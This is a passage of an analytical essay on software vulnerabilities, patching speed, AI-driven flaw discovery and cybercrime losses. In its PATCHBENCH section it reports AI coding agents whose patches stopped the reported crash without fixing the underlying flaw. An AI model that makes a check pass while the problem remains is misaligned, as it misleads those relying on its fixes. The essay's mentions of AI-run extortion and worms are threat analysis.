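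So the supply of old flaws runs down, at least in OpenBSD, but slowly. Half of the old flaws reported had survived for more than 2.6 years after the release of the first version studied. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking. Some of the fall in reports could be because researchers had lost interest in old code, although OpenBSD's reputation would have made finding a flaw in it prestigious.

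Programs get safer as they age, but developers keep adding new code, which brings new flaws. The paper's table of when each flaw appeared and disappeared lets us count all flaws, old and new. Developers fixed 73 during the first seven releases and 60 during the last seven, a fall of less than a fifth, compared with nearly half for old flaws alone.

A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD until 2020 and added nine years of the web browser Firefox. It covered 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. The number of known flaws per line of code fell over time in both programs, but not in newly written code, and today's developers did not reliably write safer code than their predecessors. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, and a tenth of the flaws lasted more than seven years in OpenBSD and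 more than four in Firefox. Shi and colleagues warn that the newest releases may look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

On this evidence, Rescorla's worst case, an effectively endless supply of flaws, looks wrong for these two programs. But both have active developers who keep searching for flaws, so the result is weak evidence about software that nobody examines.

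### The flaws that attackers keep secret

Studies of published flaws miss the ones that only attackers know about. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, had rare access to more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a group they call BUSBY. The public still did not know about over half of the underlying flaws.

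Exploits in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart looked for features that would predict how long an exploit lasted, such as the type of flaw or whether outsiders could read the program's code, but none stood out. Other people discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection in a typical year, under 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

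In Rescorla's model, a low rate of rediscovery favours keeping flaws secret. At the yearly rate of 5.7 per cent, the private phase would have to do about 17 times as much damage as the public one for reporting to be worthwhile. But the yearly rate is too low to use here, because the criminal in the model has the software's whole life to find the flaw. At the 14-year rate of 40 per cent, the private phase has to do only one and a half times as much damage.

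On the other side, Rescorla had doubted that attackers could do much damage with a flaw while it stayed secret, citing an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month. BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for years, so an attacker can do far more with one than Rescorla supposed. How much more depends on how widely the attacker uses it, because attacks on a few chosen targets are harder to notice than attacks on everybody.

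RAND's dataset is small and may be unusual, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides whether to disclose the flaws it knows about. RAND also measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy mostly worry that a rival agency will find the same flaw and keep it secret too. A separate team studied more than 4,300 flaws and found that at least two parties had independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year, a much higher figure than RAND's. That team explains in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that its question was slightly different. It estimated the risk that a second party finds a flaw, whereas RAND studied how much public discoveries deplete an intelligence agency's stockpile.

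Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the small overlap. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few searchers find any. The difference matters for the iterative view because if flaws are plentiful, an attacker who loses one to a patch can soon find another. If they are scarce and well hidden, every patch sets the attacker back, and a much better searcher could in principle find nearly all of them.

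### How fast owners installed the Heartbleed patch

Rescorla's model also depends on how many machines stay unpatched after a flaw is published. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. After it became public on 7 April 2014, researchers could track the installation of patches across the whole internet. Either side of an encrypted connection can check that the other is still there by sending a short message, which the other side sends back. The message states its own length, and the flawed code never compared this with the real length. An attacker could send almost nothing, state a length of 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was in the server's memory, including passwords and sometimes the secret key that proves the site's identity.

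Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), scanned the million most popular websites and samples of the rest of the internet. They estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first, including at least 44 of the top 100. All but five of the top 100 had the patch within a day, and all of the top 500 had it within two. At that point 11 per cent of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and 3 per cent were still vulnerable almost two months after the flaw was made public.

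The curve looks like the one for the 2008 DNS flaw, with a steep fall followed by a long tail, but most owners moved much faster. Attackers also moved faster. In 2008 a working exploit appeared 15 days after the patch. With Heartbleed, Durumeric and colleagues detected the first attempts less than 24 hours after publication, and eventually saw attempts from almost 700 sources.

"The Matter of Heartbleed" found no sign, in traffic recorded at four sites, that anyone had used the flaw before it became public. This fits Rescorla's model, in which publication starts the attacks. But the flaw would not have stayed secret for long. It had been in OpenSSL for two years when an engineer at Google found it on 21 March, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently 12 days later. Two discoveries so close together, after two years with none known, are unlikely if people search at random.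 Perhaps something drew several people to the same code at the same time, in which case the chance of rediscovery varies over time and an average hides that variation.

Site owners also needed a new secret key and certificate after installing the patch, because an attacker who had already copied the old key could go on impersonating the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10 per cent replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14 per cent of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Fewer than one in eleven of these slower sites had therefore completed the repair.

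Some of the delay was easy to fix. Three weeks after publication, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, in two waves so that the second group could serve as a comparison for the first. Operators who received a message patched 47 per cent more often. Many of the others presumably did not know about the flaw or did not realise that it affected them. But an email could not help where no patch was available, and the scans found more than 70 models of vulnerable embedded devices and software packages.

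### Removing a whole class of flaw

Heartbleed was a memory error in which the program read beyond the data it was supposed to read. A buffer overflow is a similar error in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for the data. Another common memory error, *use after free*, occurs when a program keeps using memory it has given up, which an attacker may have since filled with something else. Languages such as C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid these mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that buffer overflows were the most common type of flaw in Firefox, with 221 cases, followed by use after free, with 73. They attribute the prevalence of memory errors in both Firefox and OpenBSD to these languages.

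In a *memory-safe* language such as Rust or Java, the compiler or the running program checks each access to memory, so ordinary code cannot contain these errors. Rewriting all existing software in such a language would take enormous effort. The OpenBSD results suggest that if old code loses its flaws with age and new code adds new ones, writing only the new code in a safe language should help quickly. Google did this with its phone system, Android. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20 per cent in 2025, although most of the old C and C++ code remained.

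Like the newer protections against buffer overflows, a safe language also stops flaws that nobody has found, so it corrects flaws faster than patching them one at a time. It doesn't stop other kinds of flaw, and the online shop's invoice page would still leak if it were written in Rust.

*Formal verification* can go further. Engineers specify precisely what a program must do or must never do, then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that it complies on every possible input. This used to take too much work for nearly all software. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took around 20 years of expert labour. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) summarises the argument of the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who recommends proofs because they permanently eliminate a category of flaw instead of removing one instance at a time. Sistany accepts this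 but notes that when a proof is difficult, a team with a deadline can weaken the statement it set out to prove.

### When AI looks for the flaws

The studies of discovery above all describe people working alone or with fairly simple tools. In Chlipala's account, most software was never well protected, but it was safe because the few experts able to find serious flaws spent their time on more profitable targets.

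Software can now do much of that work. Healey traces the change to Mayhem, the winner of a US government contest for automatic hacking. Mayhem reported nearly 14,000 unique vulnerabilities in a version of Linux and narrowed them to 250 that were new and deserved attention first. It needed a dedicated team and a supercomputer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that, according to Anthropic's testers, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when directed to. Sistany recounts that Anthropic judged a broad release unwise and gave access to a limited consortium.

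Turning a flaw into an exploit has also become faster. BUSBY's experts needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had found a flaw. Mythos Preview produced eight distinct exploits from already public flaws within a few hours, for well under $20,000 according to Healey. The comparison is loose, since BUSBY was working on unpublished flaws and wanted exploits reliable enough for real operations. But public flaws are the ones that matter for patching, because attackers try to exploit them before owners install the patch.

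In Rescorla's model, AI discovery probably changes both sides of the inequality. If defenders and attackers run similar models over the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, so *p* rises and keeping quiet becomes a worse choice. This is an inference, because the rediscovery figures all come from human searchers. *C*<sub>pub</sub> also rises, because attackers can exploit a published flaw before most owners have read about it. In the example of the shops, suppose *p* is 90 per cent. If publication leads to 40 break-ins, silence leads to 45 on average, so the researcher should report. If faster exploits raise the break-ins after publication to 100, silence leads to 99, and reporting is no longer the better choice. Whether AI discovery helps defenders depends on how fast patches reach the machines.

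It also casts doubt on existing security certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, an evaluator may approve a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more skill and time than the attackers it is certified to resist would have. Sistany points out that each such certificate relies on an assumption about what an attacker's time costs. Evaluators review that assumption when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when that cost falls.

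### Can AI write the patches too?

If AI could repair flaws as fast as it finds them, defenders might keep up with attackers. On the usual tests, it comes close. In a common type of test, an AI agent is given a program with a known flaw and an input that makes it crash. The flaw counts as repaired if that input no longer crashes the program. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 per cent of the tasks in one such benchmark.

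Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected in *PATCHBENCH* that this measured the wrong thing. The benchmark used public flaws with public patches, which the models might have seen in training, and about a quarter of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the human developers' patches. Agents also tended to change the code where the program crashed rather than where the mistake was. In 92 tasks the developers had made the repair somewhere else entirely, but Codex still changed the code around the crash in 64 per cent of them.

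One example comes from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. When a command has many arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, and the part that later runs the program reads them from that list. The compiler sometimes left them unpacked because it contained a wrong number. The part that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have. The human developer corrected the number. The AI agent added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash. But a closely related command still crashed, and in other cases the program now continued with the wrong arguments and produced a wrong answer without warning.

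Shen and colleagues built a benchmark to expose this, with 213 tasks from 32 real projects, all in C or C++. They chose flaws whose proper repair is not at the place where the program crashes. They then moved these flaws into newer versions of the programs and altered the surrounding code, so that remembering the old patch would not be enough. They tested each patch with many crashing inputs, and with harmless inputs whose results had to stay the same. The three best of 11 agents stopped the original crash in more than 97 per cent of tasks. Their patches also stopped the other crashing inputs in 75 to 82 per cent of tasks, and did so while keeping the program working properly in about half. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent, and larger budgets did not help much.

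The score of about half comes from flaws chosen to be difficult, so it is too pessimistic for everyday repairs, and stronger models have appeared since. Human patches can also be faulty. In open-source projects, about 7 per cent of security fixes failed to close the hole completely and nearly 5 per cent damaged the software. The need for thorough testing should outlast these figures, because a maker who judges AI patches only by whether the reported crash has stopped will release many that don't work and believe that the flaws are gone.

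Sistany doubts that writing the patch is the slow part. A maker must also find out what else the change affects, adapt it to older versions that customers still use, schedule a release and persuade customers to upgrade. He admits that he knows of no published breakdown of how long each step takes, and that his argument fails if writing the patch turns out to take most of the time. Shen and colleagues cite a figure from Google's Project Zero that gives some idea of the delay. In 2021, makers took 52 days on average to fix the flaws reported to them.

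### The exposure window in 2026

Healey's figures on the speed of attacks and patching have become central to the pessimistic view. In five years, the time between the publication of a flaw and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from about ten months to three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch.

If the patch comes out on the day of publication, the exposure window is the second number minus the first. The table shows this window for four owners, two of whom match figures in this section (243 days is Healey's average, and 43 days is a median Sistany reports for urgent flaws).

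| Owner installs the patch after | Exposure if attacks start after 10 months | Exposure if attacks start after 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | none | none |
| 7 days | none | 6 days 21 hours |
| 43 days | none | 42 days 21 hours |
| 243 days | none | 242 days 21 hours |

Even the slowest of these owners finishes two months before the attacks begin if the gap is ten months, but only the owner whose machines update themselves is safe if the gap is three hours. An organisation that improves from 243 days to seven removes 97 per cent of its exposure, which is well worth doing, but with a three-hour gap it still finishes after the attacks begin.

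The table is not a forecast of break-ins. Healey does not specify which flaws or organisations his averages cover, and the two averages may not cover the same ones. The first confirmed attack on a flaw may happen anywhere in the world, so a given machine may be attacked much later or never. The 243-day average may also include many minor flaws that owners sensibly left for later.

The figures are less extreme for flaws that attackers are known to use, but they are getting worse. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of these flaws. Sistany quotes Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which draws on more than a billion detection records. Organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the share they had not touched rose from 12 to 16 per cent.

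Security teams did more repair work than the year before but still fell further behind. Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, counted the cases in which a listed flaw was present on a particular system. These rose by 78 per cent in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. If the repair rates in the report also hold for individual cases, the teams repaired roughly 112 million in the first year and 137 million in the second. The median time from detection to repair, among repaired cases, stayed at nine days.

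Makers also have a backlog of flaws they have found but not yet fixed, and Sistany expects it to grow as searching gets cheaper. He argues that dangerous flaws will be overrepresented in it, because makers fix the easy ones first and the hard ones are often mistakes in the basic design, on which much else depends. He concedes that the link between difficulty and danger is loose, since some of the flaws attackers value most are easy to repair. A list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would also be useful to attackers who stole it. European law does not yet do much about these backlogs. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to give an early warning within 24 hours once attackers are exploiting a flaw, but finding a flaw and putting off the fix triggers no such duty. The Act's requirements on fixing flaws start only in December 2027.

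### Who gets ahead

Healey expects the near future to resemble the years of the great worms, when attackers needed little skill because almost every machine had the same flaws. He thinks defenders will struggle to patch tens of thousands of flaws found by AI. He borrows the image of a forest fire for this period, which would clear out old software. AI might then find and repair flaws before attackers can use them, though he calls that later stage speculative. It would require most of the world to rely on a few American and Chinese companies for defence, and political decisions can interrupt their services, as when the US government briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models.

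Attacks will not harm everyone equally. A well-run organisation can probably stay ahead on flaws that have patches, provided that it installs them automatically. The largest websites dealt with Heartbleed in two days, which was good by the standards of 2014 but would be too slow against an exploit that arrives in three hours. Ordinary good management is not enough, because between 60 and 70 per cent of the flaws on CISA's list remain open after a week whatever the organisation. A well-run organisation can also use AI to search its own code before release and write new code in safe languages, but none of these measures gets anyone ahead of zero-days like BUSBY's. Healey thinks the benefits of AI defence will go mainly to such organisations, the "security one percent", and to the customers of the big platforms. He also expects patient spying against determined defenders to remain difficult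 even with AI.

Organisations that are slow to install patches are falling behind, and the publication of flaws makes their position worse. Each time a researcher or an AI model publishes a flaw, those who patch that day benefit, but attackers learn how to attack those who patch months later. In Rescorla's model, nearly all the harm from publication falls on machines without the patch. The old ten-month gap hid this conflict because most slow organisations could finish patching in time. Their best hope is to let a supplier install patches for them, as phone owners already do.

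For devices that nobody updates, the exposure window lasts from the first exploit until someone throws the device away. Healey lists industrial controls, old hospital equipment, satellites, home routers and baby monitors among the systems that usually fall outside the defences of ordinary company computers. Finding more flaws in these systems helps their owners only if it persuades someone to replace them or disconnect them from the internet. Many of them were protected only because no expert made the effort to look for flaws, and they lose that protection when flaws become easy to find.

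## How much harm has it done, and what does the absence of a catastrophe prove?

Attackers have often exploited flaws before they were patched, so the optimistic argument depends on the damage having been bearable. Estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, partly because researchers disagree about what to count.

### The yearly cost

In 2011 Detica, a subsidiary of the arms company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8 per cent of national output. Most of this supposedly came from the theft of companies' secrets, and few experts believed the estimate. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence asked for sounder numbers. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, responded in 2012 by separating three kinds of cost. If a thief pays an online shop with a stolen card number, the goods are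 a *direct loss*. Customers who hear of such thefts and stop buying online cause an *indirect loss*, which can't be assigned to any one victim. The shop's spending on its fraud filter is a *defence cost*.

The team collected the best available figure for each crime. When it had only a British or a global figure, it usually estimated the other from Britain's 5 per cent share of world output. Tax and welfare fraud, which people now commit online, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Card fraud cost tens of dollars. Common scams that exist only because of computers, such as fake antivirus programs, brought in tens of cents per citizen. But defending against the new crimes and cleaning up after them cost at least ten times what the criminals earned. One network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably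 spent more than a billion dollars blocking spam.

Anderson and colleagues refused to add up the figures in their table. A total would have mixed measured losses with very rough guesses, and they expected people to quote it without the caveats. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise and found much the same costs per citizen, although about half of all property crime had by then moved online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. This is decent evidence for the optimist, because it suggests defences against payment fraud grew along with payments.

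*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion, businesses lose another $200 billion, and defence adds $100 billion. The paper reviews 27 estimates and builds its own by scaling up a British government survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then adding figures for worldwide security spending. Such surveys ask a large sample of people whether they have been victims, so they also count those who never reported it.

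The central estimate is less than 0.5 per cent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year, and the top of the interval is less than 1 per cent. An older report from the security company McAfee, *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime*, put the cost at $945 billion, just over 1 per cent of world output at the time. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that companies selling security products gain publicity from large figures.

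Official totals cover only what victims report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26 per cent from 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). A former head of the centre thought that only 10 to 12 per cent of American victims complained to it. Lukosiute and colleagues show that estimates of worldwide losses depend heavily on that guess. They multiply the 2024 total of $16.6 billion by 10 to account for unreported crime and by 3.8 to include the rest of the world, which gives about $630 billion. If victims instead report 90 per cent of crimes, the same method gives about $70 billion.

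These totals are also a poor measure of what software flaws cost. Fraud made up 85 per cent of the losses reported in 2025, and IC3 attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud alone. Much of this fraud consists of persuading people to send money, which no patch would have prevented, although fraudsters often rely on personal data from earlier break-ins. The totals also understate losses from ransomware, in which intruders lock up a victim's files and demand payment. Victims reported only $32.3 million, but Security Point Break (2026) repeats the FBI's warning that many of them leave out the cost of downtime and repairs.

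### Worms, NotPetya and the Binance theft

The figure of over $250 billion for the worms of 1999 to 2004 comes from Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher on cyber insurance. His later study, *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer 2026), lists 24 events since 1998 that each caused many victims combined losses of at least $800 million, in 2025 dollars. Events in the same six years account for about $291 billion of the $356 billion total.

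By his own account, Johansmeyer gathered 93 published estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular lists of the worst computer viruses, and used his judgement to choose between them. Estimates for the email worm MyDoom ranged from $4 billion to $38.5 billion at the prices of the time. He chose $38 billion, partly because it agreed with the figure from mi2g, a security firm that did not publish its method and that others accused of exaggerating threats. Adjusted for inflation, his figures for MyDoom and a similar worm, SoBig, are about $73 billion each. These two doubtful figures make up 41 per cent of his total. He argues that even if the estimates are too high, the losses are small beside those from natural disasters, which cost $320 billion in 2024 alone. His total for 2003, the worst year for cyber events, was about $132 billion.

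The standard damage figure for NotPetya, a destructive worm that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017, is no firmer. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. Researchers at RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer rejects as too wide to use. He also lists an $8 billion estimate that he made off the cuff at an insurance workshop. Ukraine suffered at most about $560 million of the damage, according to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*. Most of the rest fell on bystanders such as the drug maker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and the shipping line Maersk.

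The largest recent loss is easier to measure, because anyone can follow stolen cryptocurrency on public ledgers. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to the FBI (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the full sum at over $6.3 billion. Binance first traced the break-in to one engineer's laptop and then found further points of entry. The attackers had used software that erased its own traces. American agencies and cryptocurrency companies began freezing the coins within minutes and stopped about $3 billion. The thieves, or the launderers they sold to, moved the rest through some 12,000 digital wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds.

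The exchange closed for several days and replaced the missing coins from its reserves. Its co-chief executive said that Binance would absorb the entire loss (Altus, 2026, *Binance co-CEO says customers won't lose a dime after massive $6B heist*). By 27 November the company had declared its recovery complete and lifted a freeze on withdrawals (Cabral, 2026, *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'*). For Binance's customers this was successful incident response. But roughly half of the money probably can't be recovered, and North Korea spends such money on weapons of mass destruction, according to Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official whom Greig quotes. None of the totals include the harm to the people whom those weapons threaten.

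### Harms that money misses

Even the victims of espionage struggle to estimate what it cost them. A company that discovers spies in its network often can't tell what they copied, let alone what a competitor will do with it. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore leave out the value of stolen ideas, along with harm to national security, interrupted business, deaths and lost medical care.

In May 2017 the ransomware worm WannaCry locked the computers of Britain's National Health Service, and hospitals cancelled operations. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* reports that the worm reached 150 countries and cites an estimate of around $8 billion for the whole outbreak. Johansmeyer uses $4 billion. Neither sum measures much of the harm to a patient whose operation came months late. Johansmeyer's figure of $1.6 billion for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical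 payments in the United States, also leaves out harm. It comes from an article about the parent company's expected losses, but other people depended on those payments too.

The burden is also very uneven. Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion of losses in 2025, more than a third of the FBI's total, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Anderson and colleagues suspected in 2012 that British banks' losses from card fraud had fallen partly because the banks had become better at making shops and cardholders pay. Society can bear the loss of half a per cent of world output, but a pensioner can lose all their savings.

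### Why a past average can mislead

Losses from cyber attacks have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to make up much of the total. In Johansmeyer's table, the median event cost about $5 billion, but the average is nearly $15 billion because a few events were so much larger than the others. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, so adding the tallest person in a city to a group of a thousand hardly changes the group's average.

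The security specialist Dan Geer, in *A Rubicon*, attributes heavy tails to unnoticed shared dependence. If a thousand shops each run their own payment system, a few systems fail every week and the losses average out. If all the shops rely on one payment service, most weeks pass without a failure, but one day every shop closes at once. Geer expects complex, connected systems to follow this pattern, with most days getting better and a few being worse than any before. Spare machines protect against random breakdowns but not against an intelligent attacker, who can break into an identical spare in the same way. He would rather keep alternatives that can't fail for the same reason, such as cash.

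The outage of July 2024 shows that this kind of dependence can cause harm without an attacker. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Johansmeyer puts the cost at $1.7 billion. The affected organisations had little in common except that they used the same security product and received its updates automatically.

With a heavy tail, even a long record can give a badly wrong average. Suppose a shop loses $1,000 to fraud every year and also has a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that costs it $10 million. Its expected loss is $1,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $101,000 a year. But the chance of getting through 38 years without the big attack is 0.99<sup>38</sup>, or about 68 per cent. About two in three such shops would therefore have 38 years of accounts showing an average loss of $1,000 a year, about a hundredth of the expected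 loss.

Future losses can also exceed the largest past one. In 2025, the hackers whom the FBI blames for the Binance theft took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, a record at the time. The Binance theft came within two years and was four and a half times as large.

Johansmeyer interprets his data more optimistically. He finds no sign of an existential threat to the economy, and 82 per cent of the losses in his table date from before 2005, although the internet has grown enormously since. Ten of his events cost more than $8 billion and none cost more than $80 billion, so the table doesn't suggest that losses have no upper limit. But 24 rough figures are too few to rule that out, and Geer's argument relies on how the systems are connected rather than on past losses.

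Even Andrew Odlyzko, who thinks current protections are roughly adequate, told Communications of the ACM that there will "surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'" at some unknown date. He compares it to earthquakes, wars and superstorms, which can devastate a country, and concludes that governments should prepare to recover quickly. He is confident that society can survive such an attack.

### What 38 years can rule out

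Zoellner's challenge was about the end of the world, and no cyber attack has come close to that. To see how much this proves, let *r* be the probability that in a given year an attack ruins so many essential services that civilisation cannot restore them. Assume for now that *r* is the same every year and that the years are independent. The Morris worm appeared in 1988, and by 2026 the internet had gone 38 years without such an event. The probability of a record that clean is (1 − *r*)<sup>38</sup>, which gets smaller as *r* gets larger. It falls to 5 per cent when

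*r* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/38</sup> ≈ 0.076.

Statisticians call this 7.6 per cent the *95 per cent upper bound*. If the yearly risk were any higher, the chance of a record this clean would be less than one in twenty. On its own, the record is strong evidence only against risks above this bound, and the actual risk may be far lower. A yearly risk of 7.6 per cent would mean a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.076)<sup>10</sup>, or about 55 per cent, of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years. Bringing the bound down to 1 per cent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

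Assuming a constant risk favours the optimist in one respect, because the early years hardly count as tests. Few people depended on the internet in 1988, so no attack on it could have ended civilisation. If only the last 20 years count, the bound rises to about 14 per cent. The risk may also have fallen at times. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* describes how individual hackers regularly released large worms from 1998 to 2005, until better security made this much harder. States carried out the recent major attacks.

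### Comparing explanations of the record

The record is more informative when we use it to compare estimates of the yearly risk. If the risk is 10 per cent a year, the probability of 38 years without a catastrophe is 0.9<sup>38</sup>, or 0.018. If it is 0.1 per cent, the probability is 0.999<sup>38</sup>, or 0.96. The record is about 53 times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the record should now be about 98 per cent confident of the lower one.

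| Hypothesis about the yearly risk | Probability of 38 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 65% |
| 1% | 0.68 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 1% |
| 0.1% from human attackers, 10% from capable autonomous AI systems | 0.96 | 1% with human attackers only, about 65% with such AI systems |

The record supports the optimist, because it counts heavily against the idea that an internet this insecure should have brought civilisation down long ago. But it favours a risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only 1.4 to 1, and for a catastrophe on this scale that tenfold difference matters a great deal.

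The last row of the table is the pessimists' position with numbers added for illustration. It gives the past record the same probability as a flat risk of 0.1 per cent does, since nearly all past attackers were human. The record therefore does not count against the pessimists' position, even if it reassures us about human attackers. Healey reports that researchers only recently documented the first ransomware attack in which an AI system ran the whole extortion. Even if we generously count one year of experience with autonomous attackers, one year without a catastrophe excludes only yearly risks above 95 per cent by the same 5 per cent standard.

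An optimist can fairly object that this argument is too easy, because the record fits equally well with the hypothesis that the internet is safe until 2027 and deadly afterwards, which nobody should take seriously. A hypothesis that predicts a sudden change needs some independent reason to expect one. Nothing about 2027 provides such a reason, but a shift from human to AI attackers might, if the harm has stayed small because of limits that human attackers have and AI systems lack. Counting the years without a catastrophe therefore can't settle the dispute, which depends on why none occurred.

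### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the idea that a good record can end when something new arrives. According to the hypothesis, as Nielsen (2023) explains in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, civilisation would almost certainly have to leave what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition* to survive its own technology. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone forbids, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

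In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", physicists discover that anyone can make an atomic bomb cheaply. In reality, the first bombs required the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Until the imagined discovery, every year would have looked as safe as it did in our own history. So if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people should expect a long record of safety until the dangerous invention.

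Nielsen thinks the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety where chance has tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, because someone who understands the subject can search in the right place. He is responding to the argument that if easy nukes were possible, they would have happened by now and we wouldn't be here. He imagines a planet where fire is unknown, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants eventually learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, and the magnesium burns so hot that it splits the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen that feeds the fire.

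The internet's record is better evidence than theirs, because skilled people have constantly searched for ways to attack it. They have still missed some flaws for years, and a much better searcher could find attacks that they did not. For several years, many people could easily release a worm, and the police could do little about it. Individuals released worms again and again, infecting up to tens of millions of machines. Society withstood the damage, so those worms were not the internet's version of easy nukes. GovAI expects that many people would launch data-destroying worms if AI made the necessary skill common again, and such worms could be more destructive than the old ones.

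Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the devastation of civilisation, but the point about new capabilities also applies to attacks that kill few people. A new method of emptying bank accounts would be just as absent from the record as a new method of killing. But people can observe the first few thefts, estimate how often they happen and change their defences, so their forecasts improve after being wrong at first.

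### Records that only survivors can read

The clean record is harder to interpret for cyber attacks that would kill everyone. If one had happened in 2010, nobody would be alive in 2026 to look back. Anyone who can look back will find that no such attack has happened, whether the yearly risk was 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. On this argument, known as *observation selection*, the clean record is no evidence about the risk of extinction, and the ratio of 53 to 1 falls to 1 to 1.

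Some dispute this, arguing that our survival is itself evidence. If the yearly risk had been 10 per cent, only 1.8 per cent of possible histories would have reached 2026 with anyone alive, so the fact that we are alive suggests that the risk was lower. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reasoning is valid.

The problem nearly disappears for less deadly events, even if we fully accept the argument. Across a very large number of possible histories, we can calculate what share of all the people alive in 2026 live in a history with no catastrophe. We assume that each catastrophe kills a fixed share of the population, and we ignore births and other deaths. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent and attacks that kill half of everyone, the average population shrinks each year to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 of its size. After 38 years, the share is (0.9 / 0.95)<sup>38</sup>, or about 0.13. The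 same calculation gives the other rows.

| Share of people each event kills | Clean record at 10% yearly risk | Clean record at 0.1% yearly risk | Ratio in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 0.96 | 53 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.96 | 51 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.98 | 8 to 1 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

Observation selection makes practically no difference to the evidence about the thefts, blackouts and hospital failures that people usually fear from cyber attacks. If human attackers had caused a far worse incident of this kind, nearly everyone would have lived to remember it. Observation selection would barely distort the evidence even for an attack that killed 1 per cent of the world's population, which is about 80 million people, roughly as many as died in the Second World War.

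## What has kept the harm tolerable?

Andrew Odlyzko gives perhaps the fullest explanation of why an insecure internet has caused so few disasters. He gives patching some credit, but he mainly credits protections that society had before computers.

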